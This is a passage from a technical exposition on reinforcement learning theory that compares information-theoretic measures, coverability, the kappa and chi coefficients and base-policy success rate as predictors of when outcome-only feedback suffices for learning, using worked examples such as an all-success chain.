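With $2^{20}$ strings, that is 19 episodes. An exact total on a 20-step chain has 21 possible values, so it carries up to 4.4 bits, and a similar count gives a limit of about five episodes. These limits apply to labels, but a trajectory can contain much more information if the learner doesn't know the transitions. In the combination lock with visible states, for example, the trajectory shows where the learner first chose a wrong action.

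For the all-success chain, 19 episodes is a correct lower bound but a useless estimate, since finding the string takes about half a million attempts on average. Each label contains far less than one bit because almost all labels are failures. A label that passes with probability $2^{-20}$ has an entropy of about 0.00002 bits, so collecting 20 bits takes about 980,000 episodes, which is the right order of magnitude.

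Entropy can still be misleading if the label is noisy. On a 20-step chain with summed rewards, $\Delta=0.2$ and labels of 0 or 20, each label occurs about half the time, so the label's entropy is close to one bit. But with random actions, the label provides only about 0.0014 bits of information about the hidden string.

Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore ask how much the return depends on the action. Their measure is the mutual information

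$$I(A;Z\mid S)$$

between an action $A$ and the return $Z$, given the state $S$. They argue that credit assignment is hard when this information is tiny under the policies with which learning starts, and not simply when rewards are rare. On the 20-step all-success chain with random actions, it is about a millionth of a bit per step, which correctly signals trouble.

However, an action can affect the return without being better or worse. Suppose one action always gives a return of 0.5, and another gives 0 or 1 with equal odds. Both have the same expected return, but the return reveals which action the learner took, which is a full bit of information. Adding this choice before the 20-step all-success chain raises the average information per step from a millionth of a bit to about 0.05 bits, but the chain is as hard as before.

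Learning can also fail when the data contain plenty of useful information. In one example by Barzilai and colleagues, a model must learn which of 20 bits to multiply. The verdict on each answer reveals the correct product for that prompt, which gives one linear equation (modulo 2) about the hidden selection. About 22 random prompts are usually enough to solve for it, but policy gradient makes almost no progress from a random start. The obstacle is the training method, so neither the number of bits nor the DEC explains the failure.

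### Simpler measures and their blind spots

The quantities from earlier sections are easier to interpret than the DEC, but each gives the wrong answer in some simple case.

| Measure | A case it explains | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Coverability, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ | The combination lock with visible states: $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is 4, and outcome labels are enough | The all-success chain: $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is 2, but learning takes about $2^H$ episodes |
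| The coefficients $\kappa$ and $\chi$ | The all-success chain, where both are at least exponential in $H$ | The rule "at least one step succeeds": $\kappa$ is just as large, but random actions almost always succeed |
| The base policy's success rate | One exact answer per prompt, where the first success takes $1/\alpha$ attempts on average | A 50-step chain with summed rewards: random actions almost never produce the best sequence, but regression finds it |

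Coverability can also greatly overstate the difficulty of a problem. If both step rewards in the two-step problem were linear in the chosen vector, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ would still be exponential in $d$, but a learner could estimate the $d$ coefficients from total rewards. $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ depends only on which states and actions policies can reach, not on how rewards at some of them predict rewards at others or how rewards combine into an outcome.

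The coefficients $\kappa$ and $\chi$ take the aggregation rule into account, but Ren and Xie argue that they describe independent problems and can't be merged into one measure. With step rewards, the learner doesn't need to recover rewards from outcomes, so $\kappa$ drops out but $\chi$ remains. With outcome labels and an ordinary sum, $\chi$ drops out and $\kappa$ remains. Even together they aren't sufficient, because the guarantee also depends on how well the data cover the best policy.

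The success rate is the easiest of these quantities to measure, since it only requires running the base policy and counting successes. But a low rate can be harmless, as in the third row of the table, and a model that passes half the time may still learn nothing from long problems, as in the two-chain task of Ran-Milo and colleagues.

As of late 2026, there appears to be no full characterisation of when outcome feedback is enough. The DEC comes closest in the online setting, but computing it requires specifying every environment that might be the real one. The success rate requires no such list, but it predicts difficulty only if one also knows how success depends on the individual steps.
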